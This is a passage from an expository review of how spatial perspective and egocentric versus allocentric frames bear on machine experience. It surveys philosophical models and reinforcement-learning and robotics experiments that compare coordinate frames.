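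In their 2025 paper, Klein and Barron say that room-cleaning robots probably don't perform the transformation π, even if we can describe them as moving, locating themselves and mapping the world. They think the way a system solves these problems is what matters. Philosophers call this kind of view "realizer functionalism". It uses a role, here that of the interface, to identify the mechanism that performs that role in living things, and the theory is then about that mechanism.

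They see a close relationship between a phenomenal interface and deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. But they add that existing forms are "mostly feedforward" and apparently far less efficient than the recurrent networks of real brains. Signals in a feedforward network pass from input to output without looping back, while in a recurrent network earlier activity becomes part of the input to later activity.

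They say it is an open, empirical question whether any artificial system performs π. The right description of π will almost certainly concern information processing, so being made of silicon doesn't disqualify a machine. But they see no guarantee that any existing system performs π, and it isn't obvious to them that any plausible extension of one would.

Agents with recurrent memory, which carry a latent state from one moment to the next, are an important exception, and the word "mostly" allows for them. Many learning agents that navigate from a limited view work this way. If feedforward processing were the only obstacle, these agents would already have overcome it.

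Some artificial agents also receive a record of their last action, which can serve as an efference copy that they could use to correct for their own movement. An agent that has just turned left could learn to expect the whole scene to shift right, and to treat only the remaining change as movement in the world. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may find an easier way to earn the reward.

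Recurrence might still matter in a way that a latent state doesn't capture. Over a fixed number of steps, a large enough feedforward network can produce the same outputs as a recurrent one by using a separate copy of the layers for each step. The two networks then differ only in how they produce those outputs. That difference could matter on Klein and Barron's theory, which is about how systems solve their problems, but they don't say what kind of recurrence is necessary. A single vector passed from one step to the next may be a poor match for the many loops in an insect's brain.

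Most of these agents are less like the bee in how they handle value. Their reward is usually a single number, so the designer has already decided how different goals trade off. Many agents learn a policy directly, without estimating a value for each action. An agent with no hunger or battery level to manage also lacks a changing bodily state that could make the same object attractive at one time and not at another.

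None of these differences is permanent. Researchers already study reinforcement learning with several objectives, and a designer could give a recurrent agent an energy supply, several kinds of reward and a separate value estimate for each. The agent's problem would then match the description of the bee's quite closely. Klein and Barron could still deny that the agent solves it in the right way, but they call π "as yet unknown". Until someone specifies π well enough to look for it inside a network, the theory can't be used to determine whether such an agent has experience, and the exclusion of room-cleaning robots rests on a judgement of plausibility rather than a test.

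## Mathematical and computational models of spatial perspective

Klein and Barron have not yet specified the transformation that their theory of experience depends on. Other accounts of spatial perspective can be written as equations, and researchers have implemented several of them as programs. A program can show that certain components are enough to produce a behaviour or an internal code. Whether the result amounts to a perspective depends on what the programmer put in and what the program does with it.

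### Learning space by predicting sensations

Poincaré, whose work Klein and Barron draw on, wanted to know why people perceive a uniform three-dimensional space when the signals reaching their senses have no such structure. He started from sensory changes that a perceiver can cancel by moving. If a lamp moves one metre away, its image shrinks, and walking one metre towards it restores the earlier image, but no movement can undo a change in the lamp's colour. Walking one metre would also cancel the same retreat by a chair or a dog, so the movement needed doesn't depend on what the object is. Poincaré thought that the concept of space comes from such movements.

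Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, turned this idea into a machine-learning experiment. Their simulated agent has a fixed base and a movable sensor. It receives its motor state, such as its joint angles, and its sensory state, such as a camera image, but no indication that either relates to space. A network is trained to predict the next sensory state from the current motor and sensory states and the next motor state. One part of the network converts each motor state into a short list of numbers, *h*, and another part uses these lists to make the prediction. Training penalises only wrong predictions, so it never directly rewards *h* for resembling a position.

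An example shows why such a code might still come to resemble a position. Suppose a camera slides along a rail, and motor settings A, B, C and D put it at 0, 10, 30 and 40 cm. The camera sees a lamp from A and a door from B. Then the whole room slides 30 cm along the rail, so the camera sees the lamp from C and the door from D. If the step from A to B changes the code by the same amount as the step from C to D, the network can use the same rule in both cases, that this change leads from the lamp to the door. Equal distances in the room then correspond to equal differences in the code, even if the motor settings are spaced differently.

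The researchers compared three kinds of experience. In the first, the surroundings moved at random during each step, which made accurate prediction impossible. In the second, the surroundings never moved. In the third, they stayed still during each step but moved between steps, as in the example of the rail. The researchers used two measures to compare the codes with the sensor's true positions. The first was high when nearby positions had distant codes. The second was high when distances between codes, after the best linear fit to the true positions, differed from the real distances.

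Each condition ran 50 times. In a simple grid world, the network's codes for positions were arbitrary when the surroundings moved during a step. When the surroundings never moved, nearby positions had nearby codes, but the distances were distorted. When the surroundings moved between steps, the codes also matched the distances. A simulated three-jointed arm carrying a 16-by-16-pixel camera around a room gave broadly similar results, but when the room was static, the network sometimes gave similar codes to distant places that looked alike. Moving the room between steps removed this confusion.

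Earlier work had suggested the same. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018), an agent built the same internal structure in each environment it explored. In *Discovering space* (2018), equal displacements of a stick produced internal changes of different sizes until the agent used such displacements as a standard for measuring distance.

The code in the 2019 experiment is egocentric in one respect, because a given motor state has the same code wherever the room is. But a frame of reference needs an origin, and the code does not specify one. Poincaré's cancelling movements determine only which displacements are equal, and those equalities would still hold if the whole set of codes were shifted or evenly stretched. The code also gives the position of the sensor relative to the base, not the position of the lamp relative to the agent. And the agent moves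 at random, so nothing it does depends on where things are. It has learned which movements lead to which views. That would be useful for a functional perspective, but the agent doesn't yet have one.

*Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026) defines perceptual states through the link between movements and views. Two histories put an agent in the same perceptual state exactly when every plan it could follow from then on would give the same probabilities of future observations. A robot would therefore be in the same perceptual state in two identical-looking corridors, unless some route would eventually reveal a difference. The definition involves possible actions but no goals, so it applies to the random explorer as well as to a foraging bee.

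An agent's behavior during learning affects the representation it develops. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), agents that explored a branching maze developed latent states that branched like the maze, and they predicted the maze more accurately than agents that mostly exploited what they knew. Training did not directly reward this branching structure.

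### Whether a motionless observer could learn space

Poincaré also made a stronger claim: "A motionless being could never have acquired the concept of space." He added that the movements would have to be voluntary. In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on networks that had learned from images or video without controlling a camera.

They took pairs of images from a camera moving through an otherwise still room and tested whether the difference between a network's internal features for the two images could be used to work out how the camera had moved and turned. A direct linear readout failed, so they trained a small additional network, the "Poincaré adapter", to reshape the features before the subtraction. With it, features from the image model DINOv2 gave an average R² of about 0.65 in three rooms, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the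 average movement. In the most favourable room of another dataset, the method worked even for pairs of images that showed almost none of the same surfaces (R² = 0.71). But across 707 scenes, DINOv2 did better than guessing the average in only 31%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a motionless observer can discover the structure of space "to some extent". The result is good evidence that passive images contain more information about movement than Poincaré supposed. But the adapter learned from records of the camera's actual movements, which a motionless observer would lack. Nothing in the rooms moved or changed, so the networks also never had to distinguish a change of position from a change of state, which Poincaré thought required movement. The researchers acknowledge this second limit. In a small trial with people moving about, an adapter with prior training could still recover the camera's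 turns but not its changes of position.

The features also contained no usable fixed origin. An attempt to read out the camera's absolute position and direction, instead of its movement between two images, failed completely (R² = −3.36). Like the simulated arm, the vision model captured how viewpoints are related without marking any of them as "here".

### Grush's filter: predict, compare, correct

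An agent that knows how its movements change its view can keep track of things by prediction, but errors add up if it relies on prediction alone. When Chen and colleagues chained several predicted movements without using new images, the predicted direction of view stayed accurate but the predicted position drifted.

In *The emulation theory of representation* (2004), Grush proposes that the brain contains emulators, circuits that model the body and its surroundings. An efference copy of each motor command drives the emulator in parallel with the body, so the brain has a prediction before the sensory signals arrive. To explain how the brain might combine the prediction with these signals, Grush uses the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating a system's state from imperfect predictions and measurements.

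Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a lamp. It estimates that the lamp is 10 metres ahead, and the variance of this estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.6. The robot then commands a movement of 2 metres.

1. **Predict.** The lamp should now be 8 metres ahead. Because the wheels may have slipped, the filter adds 0.4 to the variance, making it 1.0.
2. **Compare.** A range sensor, whose readings have a variance of 0.25, gives a distance of 7.5 metres. This is 0.5 metres less than predicted.
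3. **Correct.** The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the two variances, or 1.0/(1.0 + 0.25) = 0.8. The new estimate is 8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 7.6 metres, and the variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 1.0 = 0.2.

A less reliable sensor would have moved the estimate less. If a pillar hides the lamp, the robot can still predict how far away it is. After moving another 2 metres, the robot estimates that the lamp is 5.6 metres ahead, with a variance of 0.6. Grush also uses emulators to explain imagery, in which the brain runs the model without moving the body.

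The filter thus keeps an egocentric location available after the sensation that produced it has ended. But it works equally well in other frames. If the lamp is at the 20-metre mark on a map of the corridor, the same calculation can place the robot at 12.4 metres on the map instead of placing the lamp 7.6 metres from the robot. A warehouse computer that received a forklift's motor commands and sensor readings could also run the filter for the forklift. Its estimates would be as accurate as the forklift's own, but they would only keep track of coordinates unless the computer used them to control the forklift.

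Grush's *Skill theory v2.0* separates the capacity for emulation from the formation of dispositions to act and, in the spirit of Evans, gives dispositions the central role in spatial content. Grush therefore does not claim that the filter alone makes a representation spatial. A simulated agent could have either capacity without the other. Suppose one agent turns towards visible lamps but has no emulator, so it loses track of a lamp as soon as a pillar hides it. A second agent has an emulator and knows exactly how far away the lamp is, but has no dispositions to act on that information. On Grush's account, only the first agent represents lamps as being in a direction from it, even though the second has better estimates.

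This still leaves out the felt side of egocentric space, which Grush calls "spatial purport". *Explaining “spatial purport of perception”* finds considerable shortcomings in Grush's explanation of it, and extends the account using active inference, a theory in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what a system expects and what it senses. Grush also thinks a subject needs more than a running estimate of where things are. In *Self, World and Space* (2000), he argues that representing oneself as a subject in an objective world requires being able to represent oneself as one object among others in space. The robot in the corridor could do this only if it also had something like the map.

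### How a projective map makes size depend on viewpoint

The projective consciousness model, developed by David Rudrauf, Kenneth Williford and their colleagues, starts from how the world looks. A distant lorry looks smaller than a near one, and parallel rails seem to converge. In ordinary egocentric coordinates, a lorry is as wide at 100 metres as at 10, and parallel rails stay the same distance apart. The researchers propose that consciousness arranges its contents in a three-dimensional projective space, which they call the field of consciousness.

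In two dimensions, their map takes an object *a* units ahead and *b* units to the left to

(*a*/(1 + *ka*), *b*/(1 + *ka*)),

where *k* is a positive number that sets how quickly things shrink with distance. Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness*, arrive at this form from four requirements. The agent must be at the origin, the directions of its axes must stay the same, nothing in front of it may end up infinitely far away, and nearby objects must keep their size. With *k* = 0.1, the value in their simulations, an object one unit wide changes as follows.

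| Real distance ahead | Apparent width | Apparent distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 9 |

The object's apparent distance is always less than 10, however far away the object is. The map keeps depth as well as direction, unlike a photograph, so each apparent position corresponds to exactly one real position.

The projection is also meant to guide action. Rudrauf and colleagues note that people's reported fear of a dangerous object, such as a snake, falls roughly in inverse proportion to its distance, as apparent size does in the model. They assume liking works the same way. Each object has a preference score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and its perceived value moves further from neutral as its apparent size grows. If a liked cube scores 0.9 and its apparent size gives it a weight of 0.25, its perceived value is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75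 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the agent imagines moving closer and the weight rises to 0.5, the perceived value rises to 0.7. The agent compares such imagined views with an ideal view of high value and low uncertainty, then makes the first move of the sequence that comes closest to it.

In the simulations, two agents moved around a floor with two cubes. One test put a disliked cube between an agent and a cube it liked. An agent that looked only two moves ahead tended to flee. One that looked three moves ahead could tolerate the disliked cube looming larger for a while, and went around it. Over 100 trials with different starting positions, looking further ahead brought the agent closer to the liked cube. In another test, an agent that took on its companion's preferences ended up looking at the same cube as its companion. An agent that believed its companion disliked it still reached its favourite cube,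 but by a detour. One that also believed its companion was always paying attention to it fled and never reached the cube. The researchers then replayed some of these movements on small Cozmo robots.

These agents have a functional perspective by the standard used so far, because how things appear from an agent's position determines where it moves. The simulations also show that the model can produce recognisable patterns of approach and avoidance. However, Rudrauf and colleagues chose the preferences and the number of moves to produce those patterns, and did not try to fit data from people. They also did not compare the projective agents with agents that used distance directly, which could have behaved in much the same way.

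### Whether projection explains curiosity

Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues (2025) compared two geometries in *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent’s internal space*. Their agent has no preferences and chooses moves only by how much information it expects to gain about an object's location. They proved that with Euclidean coordinates no move is better than staying still, whereas with projective coordinates the agent approaches the object. In simulations, the projective agent went straight to the object and the Euclidean agent stayed where it was, partly because its program kept it still when all moves were equally good.

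Both agents have a sensor whose errors are a fixed size in the agent's internal space. In projective space, approaching an object magnifies it, so moving closer makes the sensor more accurate. With *k* = 0.1, an internal error of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.1 units in the real world when the object is very close, but to about 0.4 units in depth and 0.2 to the side when it is 10 units away.

A Euclidean agent would behave the same way if its sensor were less accurate at a distance, as most cameras are. The expected gain in information is the same whichever of two interchangeable coordinate systems describes the object and the readings, so rewriting the projective agent and its errors in Euclidean coordinates would not change its choices. The proof therefore shows that errors that grow with distance make it worthwhile to approach, and that projective geometry is one way to build in such errors.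 Projective geometry might still be convenient, because a single transformation handles every object and every imagined viewpoint. In Simon's terms, the two descriptions are informationally equivalent but may not be computationally equivalent.

### Subjectivity or a camera image

Computer graphics and virtual reality use projective geometry to compute what a virtual camera would show. If this geometry were enough for subjectivity, every video game that uses it would have subjectivity. Proponents of the model can reply that its map, unlike a camera image, keeps depth, serves imagination and planning, and combines the senses in one space. They also use the model to explain the Moon illusion, in which the Moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, although a camera would record it at the same size. They propose that the brain recalibrates the projection to suit the context. The model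 therefore describes something about human experience that a photograph does not capture.

The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* points out that the projective model treats features of experience, including its spatial perspective, both as axioms and as things to explain. A model that assumes experience is perspectival can work out what follows from that assumption, but it can't explain why a system with the right geometry would experience anything. *The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness* (2024) adds that nobody has implemented the neural process that the projective model requires.

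*The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* offers a more specific link to subjectivity. The point from which the projection is made can't appear as an object within the field and is only implied by the field's structure. This resembles Merker's remark that an eye can't see itself. But a camera is also missing from the photograph it takes, so this absence doesn't by itself establish subjectivity.

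In these simulations, an agent predicts what its companion will do by computing a second projection from the companion's position. Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans for immersive psychological research*, used this ability in simulated people that could correctly estimate how many layers of "she thinks that I think" another was using. Each agent therefore contains several projections with the same geometry, centred on different bodies. One is the agent's own because it receives the agent's sensory information and the agent acts from its origin. Projective structure can't be what makes a perspective someone's own, because all the projections have it.

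Newer work applies the model more broadly but does not close this gap. *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026) uses the model in an account of consciousness as fundamentally relational, and stresses that the projective space is supposed to organise all the contents of consciousness, not just visual ones.

### Acting without a coordinate frame

All these models give the agent an internal space. Glennerster (2023) argues in *Understanding 3D vision as a policy network* that vision may not need one. In this account, the brain stores something like a long list of reflexes, each linking a view and a goal to an action. Reinforcement learning researchers would call the whole list a policy.

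Glennerster starts with a baby who can move its eyes but can't yet move around. If there are five things to look at, there are 5 × 4 = 20 eye movements from one to another. The baby can learn each as a rule, such as "when looking at the door and wanting to see the lamp, make this movement." The goal has to be part of the rule because the same view may require different actions. Someone making tea sees the same kettle before and after it boils, but should reach for it only afterwards. Together, the 20 rules capture the directions of the five things relative to one another, although the baby stores no list of directions.

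Movement through space refines the same scheme. The eye movements a hiker makes between distant peaks stay almost the same over a large area, so they give only the hiker's rough location. The angles between nearby trees and the peaks change after a few steps, so they narrow the location down. Glennerster compares this to a postal address, in which two houses share a street but not a number. The eye movements between distant peaks are both egocentric, because they concern angles at the eye, and allocentric, because they hardly change when the hiker moves.

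Unlike coordinates, separate rules don't have to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone has learned that the door is 20° to the right of the lamp and the window is 15° to the right of the door. In a coordinate frame, the window must be 35° to the right of the lamp. A set of separate rules could instead include a 33° eye movement from the lamp to the window, even though no single layout would fit all three angles. Glennerster reports an experiment in which people viewed a scene in virtual reality, walked down a corridor and then pointed to where the objects had been. Their pointing was roughly right, but it had systematic errors that a single distorted internal model could not easily explain. This fits a policy better than a frame, although people might have had a frame and used it badly.

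Doing without a frame becomes harder when a new object is added. A sixth object adds one entry to a list of directions, but it adds ten eye movements to the list of rules, to and from each of the other five objects. A trained network need not learn all ten separately, because it can generalise from similar cases. Glennerster points to networks that can produce a view of an unfamiliar room from a new position, given one or two images of it. But the more accurate such a network is, the more its rules behave as if they came from a single layout.

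Glennerster's other main argument is that nobody has shown how neurons could convert a whole visual scene from the eye's coordinates to the world's as the observer moves. *A neural-level model of spatial memory and imagery* partly meets this challenge by simulating one group of neurons that represents boundaries, landmarks and objects relative to the body, another that represents them relative to the surroundings, and a circuit that converts between the two. This makes the conversion more plausible but doesn't show that brains perform it. Glennerster says that such a demonstration would count against the policy view, and suggests another test with rats, whose grid cells fire at regularly spaced places. If experimenters changed the length of the corridor between two rooms and the firing pattern still continued consistently from one room to the other, the brain would seem to be imposing its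 own coordinate system.

Chen and colleagues used an adapter to adjust the image features produced by vision models. By adding a fixed change to the adapted features of one image, they could find a view close to the one the camera would reach after a given movement, without reconstructing the room in three dimensions. In three rooms, the view they found was within their widest margin of error 74% of the time, compared with 52% when they assumed that the camera hadn't moved. So a system can anticipate views without a model of the scene, as Glennerster predicts. But the method worked because the adapter had arranged the features along the directions in which a camera can move and turn, which comes close to supplying a coordinate system.

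If Glennerster is right, an agent could turn towards the lamp, reach for the cup and find its way home without storing where any of them is. It would still have a functional perspective, because the actions its views trigger would depend on where things are from its position. An explicit egocentric frame would then be unnecessary for a point of view, as well as insufficient for one. The frame might still describe the agent well. When all the agent's rules fit one layout, an observer can summarise them as locations relative to its body, whether or not the network contains coordinates. When the rules conflict, as with the 33° eye movement, no single egocentric map describes what the agent does, although it still acts from its own position.

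## Experiments that change the frame an agent is given

To test how far the bookkeeping objection holds, researchers can train two copies of the same network on the same task, giving one map coordinates and the other agent-centred coordinates. They can then compare how well the two learn and how they cope with new situations.

### Learning about a wall once or many times

In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) ran one of the simplest comparisons of this kind. The agent moves left, right, up or down in a 7-by-7 grid with walls around the edge, and earns a reward for reaching a star. Each game has its own starting square and star position. Charniak trained agents on between 1 and 16 games and tested them on 10 new ones, always placing the star in a square where it had never appeared during training.

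In map coordinates, the network receives the room as a list of 49 squares, numbered from 0, with the contents of each. Suppose the agent is in square 15, next to the left-hand wall, and tries to move left. The move wastes a turn, so training weakens the connection between "agent in square 15" and "move left". Two rows down, in square 29, the agent again has the wall on its left. But "agent in square 29" has separate connections, which training has not yet changed, so the network has to learn about the wall again.

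In the agent-centred version, the agent is always in the middle of a larger grid of 11 by 11 squares, and the room shifts around it. The agent is always in square 60, and a wall immediately to its left is always in square 59, so whatever the network learns about a wall in square 59 applies everywhere in the room. What it learns about the star also carries over, because even when the star is in a map square that is new to the network, it is often in the same position relative to the agent as an earlier star.

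The table gives the share of test games that the agents completed within 100 moves, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Training games | Map coordinates | Agent-centred | Agent-centred, with built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 89% |
| 2 | 20% | 62% | 91% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 8 | 24% | 93% | 100% |
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 100% |

Both versions show the whole room, including the walls, so either can be reconstructed from the other. In Simon's terms they are informationally equivalent, and the gap between 28% and 90% comes from how the network has to process the information. The size of the gap depends on the network, which here had very little ability to combine facts about different squares. Another learning method failed almost completely on the map, though Charniak grants that a much larger network with much more training could probably manage.

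Charniak calls the second format egocentric. It is centred on the agent, but its axes stay aligned with the room instead of turning with the agent, so learning not to walk into a wall on the left teaches the agent nothing about a wall on the right. Charniak also built rotations and mirror images into the network, so that what the agent learned about one direction applied to all four. The last column of the table shows the results.

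*Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) describes rotating the video game image an agent receives so that its character always faces the same way, shifting the image to keep the character in the middle, and cropping out everything beyond the character's immediate surroundings. Agents trained this way in only five environments generalized much better to new ones. However, cropping also changes how much the agent sees, so the improvement can't be attributed to the frame alone.

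### Separating the frame from the limited view

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) ran controls for this problem in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. They asked why agents that learned in a simulated three-dimensional room generalised better than agents that learned in a flat grid world. The agents followed instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". In training, they learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on the bed. The test was to put the other seven there.

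Agents that saw the three-dimensional room from a first-person perspective succeeded in 63% of test trials, compared with 40% for agents that saw the whole 9-by-9 grid-world room from above. Both kinds had been almost perfect in training. The researchers then made the grid world scroll, so that the agent saw a 5-by-5 window centered on itself. This made the training task harder, and training accuracy fell to 93%, but test accuracy rose to 60%.

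The scrolling window hides much of the room, so an agent that can't see the bed has to remember where it is. This might have forced it to form more robust memories. To check, Hill and colleagues trained agents with a scrolling window twice as large as the room, which kept everything in view. These agents scored 64%, so the restricted view did not explain the benefit of the scrolling window.

The fixed view might also have been harder because the agent's position can be hidden. In the grid world, an object that the agent picks up covers it, so the agent could be under any of the objects on the screen. In the scrolling version, the agent is always in the middle. But when the researchers made the agent visible behind the object it was carrying in the fixed view, it scored 38%, no better than the 42% it scored when hidden.

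These figures are rough because each condition had only five networks, and the networks differed greatly. The researchers think the benefit probably comes from the agent always appearing in the same place, which need not be the centre. If so, a view that kept the agent in the bottom left-hand corner should work equally well, though they do not report trying one.

Giving an agent local cues in addition to map coordinates isn't a test of frames, though it can look like one. In *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) recorded people collecting coins in a virtual field 160 metres across. They trained networks to imitate each of 50 recorded paths, then improved the networks by reinforcement learning. Some agents received only their position on the map. Others also received two cues that the researchers call egocentric: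 whether a coin was within view, up to 8 metres away, and the direction of the nearest one. The agents with the cues did better in all 50 comparisons.

The result shows that being able to detect coins helps, since the agents without the cues couldn't detect them at all and would probably have done worse whatever frame they used. The cue also gave the coin's direction as a compass direction, such as north or north-east, which doesn't change when the agent turns. Agents that had only the cues, without a map position or memory, also did worse.

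### Matching what an agent sees to how it moves

An agent's actions also have a frame. "Go forward" depends on which way the agent is facing, unlike "go north". Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, varied the frames of the agent's observations and actions separately, in a task based on an experiment with chimpanzees. In the experiment, a subordinate chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one couldn't see some of it. In the simulation, the subordinate agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 if the dominant agent can see it.

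The researchers first trained a network on the opening scene of each game, with no movement, to judge whether the dominant could see the food. The network passed 90% accuracy after 4 rounds of training with map coordinates, but had reached only about 83% after 20 rounds with egocentric coordinates.

The same reasoning explains much of this result, even though it looks like the opposite of Charniak's. The dominant and the food always started within the same block of 5 by 5 squares, and the dominant could face four ways, which allows 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements. On the map, an arrangement looks the same whichever row the subordinate starts in. From the subordinate's position, it appears in a different place for each of the 11 possible rows. The judgement concerned a relation between the dominant and the food, and the egocentric frame shifted both.

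The results changed when the agent also had to fetch the food. An agent with egocentric vision and egocentric movements ate the food in 93% of the games in which it was safe to do so, and left it alone in 99% of the others. An agent with map vision and compass movements ate the safe food in 78% of games, and an agent with map vision and egocentric movements did about as well. An agent with egocentric vision and compass movements ate the safe food in only 33% of games.

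That last agent could see that the food was straight ahead, but its input did not include its heading, so it couldn't tell whether "ahead" was north or east. It always started facing east and had a memory, so it could in principle have kept track of its turns, but it evidently didn't learn to do this reliably. The agents with map vision did receive their own position and heading, so their lower scores are better evidence that the frame itself affects how hard a task is. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers used a 13-by-13 world for map vision and an 11-by-11 world for egocentric vision to keep the networks the same size.

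Labash and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a given quantity from a network's activity, to predict whether the dominant saw the food. It did so reliably for three of the four kinds of agent. So at least two of the three weaker kinds had this information, and at least part of their difficulty was in turning it into the right movements.

The researchers consider the objection that their agents learned a coordinate transformation rather than "true perspective taking". They reply that similar transformations in mammalian brains support basic forms of perspective taking. They also accept that the agents probably didn't reconstruct what the dominant saw, and that the agents needed thousands of practice games, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training. The objection is about the agent's grasp of another's viewpoint, so it doesn't settle whether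 the agent uses the food's location relative to itself, which a functional perspective of its own requires.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the match between vision and movement also mattered in simulated crowds. Their pedestrians received the positions of goals and neighbours in absolute, relative (centred on the pedestrian but aligned with the map) or egocentric coordinates. The researchers combined these formats with four ways of moving. In two, the pedestrian set its velocity or acceleration along the map's axes, and in the other two it turned and then moved in the direction it faced.

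A frame can do badly in such a comparison only because the training settings suit a different frame. To reduce this risk, the researchers tried 150 settings for each of the 12 combinations, or 1,800 training runs, and compared the best five for each. Twelve pedestrians had to cross a circle to the opposite side. Agents with egocentric observations earned the highest rewards, and those that also controlled their turning and speed directly did best.

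The advantage disappeared when Kwiatkowski and colleagues placed starting points and goals at random. Absolute observations combined with velocities along the map's axes then performed best. They point out that pedestrians mostly walk forward in the other scenarios, while in this one the goal could be in any direction. A pedestrian that can move in any direction without first turning gains little from knowing where its goal is relative to the way it is facing.

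### Centring the frame on the player, the target or the ball

These early experiments used small networks and simple worlds, and many systems still received absolute coordinates afterward. In October 2026, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents received a list of the objects in a scene, with each object's position and velocity. The researchers chose one object as the anchor and described every other object relative to it.

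The researchers first trained agents on 13 Atari video games, usually with the player's character as the anchor for relative coordinates. They scored the agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Relative coordinates raised the score from 0.54 to 1.10 with a transformer, a type of network suited to relating the items in a list to one another, and from 0.62 to 0.77 with a simpler network. A few games account for most of the difference between the two gains. In *Pong*, the transformer did worse with relative coordinates, perhaps because where things are on the screen matters in that game.

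The researchers also shifted the whole scene within the picture after training. The transformer with absolute coordinates lost half its score, and the one with relative coordinates lost about 1%, because the shift leaves relative coordinates unchanged. If a robot at (2,1) and a lamp at (5,5) both move 10 units east, the lamp's position minus the robot's is still (3,4). The researchers prove that the same holds for rotations when the frame turns with the anchor. Charniak raised the possibility that convolutional networks, which apply the same filters all over an image, would get this benefit without a change of frame. In these tests, convolutional agents that played from the raw picture lost 88% of their score when the scene shifted.

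In the experiments so far, the anchor was the agent's own character, so the improvement seemed to come from the egocentric frame. Derstroff and colleagues tested this with a game of tag in which a player has to catch a fleeing target among five distractors. The objects have headings, so the frame could turn with its anchor as well as move with it. The table gives the typical number of catches in 500 steps.

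| Anchor of the frame | Transformer | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| The player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| The target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The landmark's allocentric frame protects an agent against shifts of the whole scene as well as the player's frame does, but it didn't help the agent learn to catch anything. Protection against shifts is therefore a separate benefit from ease of learning.

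The transformer did almost as well with a frame centred on the target as with one centred on the player. Both frames make it easy to read the relation between player and target, which the game depends on. With the simpler network, the player's frame was about twice as good, though the results with the target's frame varied widely. The player's frame may also help because it matches the player's movements, which are steered relative to its own heading.

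The researchers used the ball as the anchor for table football, because the agent controls eleven figures, none of which is an obvious centre. The resulting agents scored 49,927 of 50,000 goals against the same transformer with absolute coordinates. The researchers chose all the anchors themselves and list automatic selection as future work.

### Robot arms that act in a camera's frame

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The images are in the camera's frame, but the movements are usually in a frame fixed to the robot's base. As with the panned camera, the network can relate the two only if it has information about the camera's position and orientation.

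A network trained with the camera in one place may simply memorise how directions in the image correspond to directions in which the robot moves. Suppose it has to move the gripper 10 centimetres to the right, as seen by the camera. If somebody has since turned the camera by 15°, the network will move the gripper in a direction that is 15° off, leaving it about 2.6 centimetres from its target. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, found that moving the camera 15° around the robot cut one leading model's success rate in simulation from about 65% to 6%.

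Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, trained the same model to express its movements in the frame of either the robot's base or the camera. They used five simulated tasks and a very large number of camera positions. The camera's frame gave better results, raising the success rate by about 14% for one variant of the model. But the base-frame and camera-frame versions did not have quite the same information. A separate calculation used the camera's known position to convert the camera-frame version's output into commands for the arm, while the base-frame version had to work out that position from the picture.

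Li and colleagues removed this advantage by making the network estimate the camera's placement itself. A fixed calculation then used that estimate to convert the network's movements into the base's frame. From camera positions not seen in training, average success in simulation rose from 33% to 51% for one model and from 28% to 38% for another. On a real arm, with the camera moved by 15°, it rose from 16% to 29% and from 15% to 33%, so most attempts still failed.

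The two frames need not match if the network's input shows how they are related. *AxisGuide* (2026) describes a method that expresses the robot's movements in the base's frame and draws that frame's axes into each camera image. This supports a more general reading of the earlier results, that the network needs an easy mapping from images to movements and that a shared frame is one way to provide it.

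In the experiments with arms, the useful frame was that of a camera that stood beside the robot and did not move with the arm. Li and colleagues call this an egocentric perspective, but it is one only if the camera counts as part of the robot. Alsmith might accept that it does, on the ground that the camera and arm form one body for the purposes of action. If the camera is not part of the robot, the robot works best in a frame centred on something other than itself.

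An outside camera can also show a robot what it can't see from where it is. In *BeyondEgo* (2026), a humanoid robot that used only its own viewpoint succeeded in 48% of trials across five tasks. Two ways of adding an outside camera raised this to 74% and 84%, and further training in predicting both views raised it to 92%. The comparison shows that one egocentric view was not enough for these tasks, but it doesn't show that the outside frame is better, because the second camera also added information.

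The format of the input can affect a model's performance even after training. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) reports a test in which a small vision-language model answered questions about scenes photographed from several places. Without further training, the model scored 41.4 with an allocentric map, 45.5 with an egocentric one and 52.2 with both.

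### What a better frame is evidence of

The choice of frame affects what a network learns in training, contrary to the bookkeeping objection, which held that the choice makes no difference. Charniak's two agents were given the same room, but one learned to find the star and the other mostly didn't. Any explanation of how an agent comes to behave sensibly in a new place therefore has to include the frame in which it receives information.

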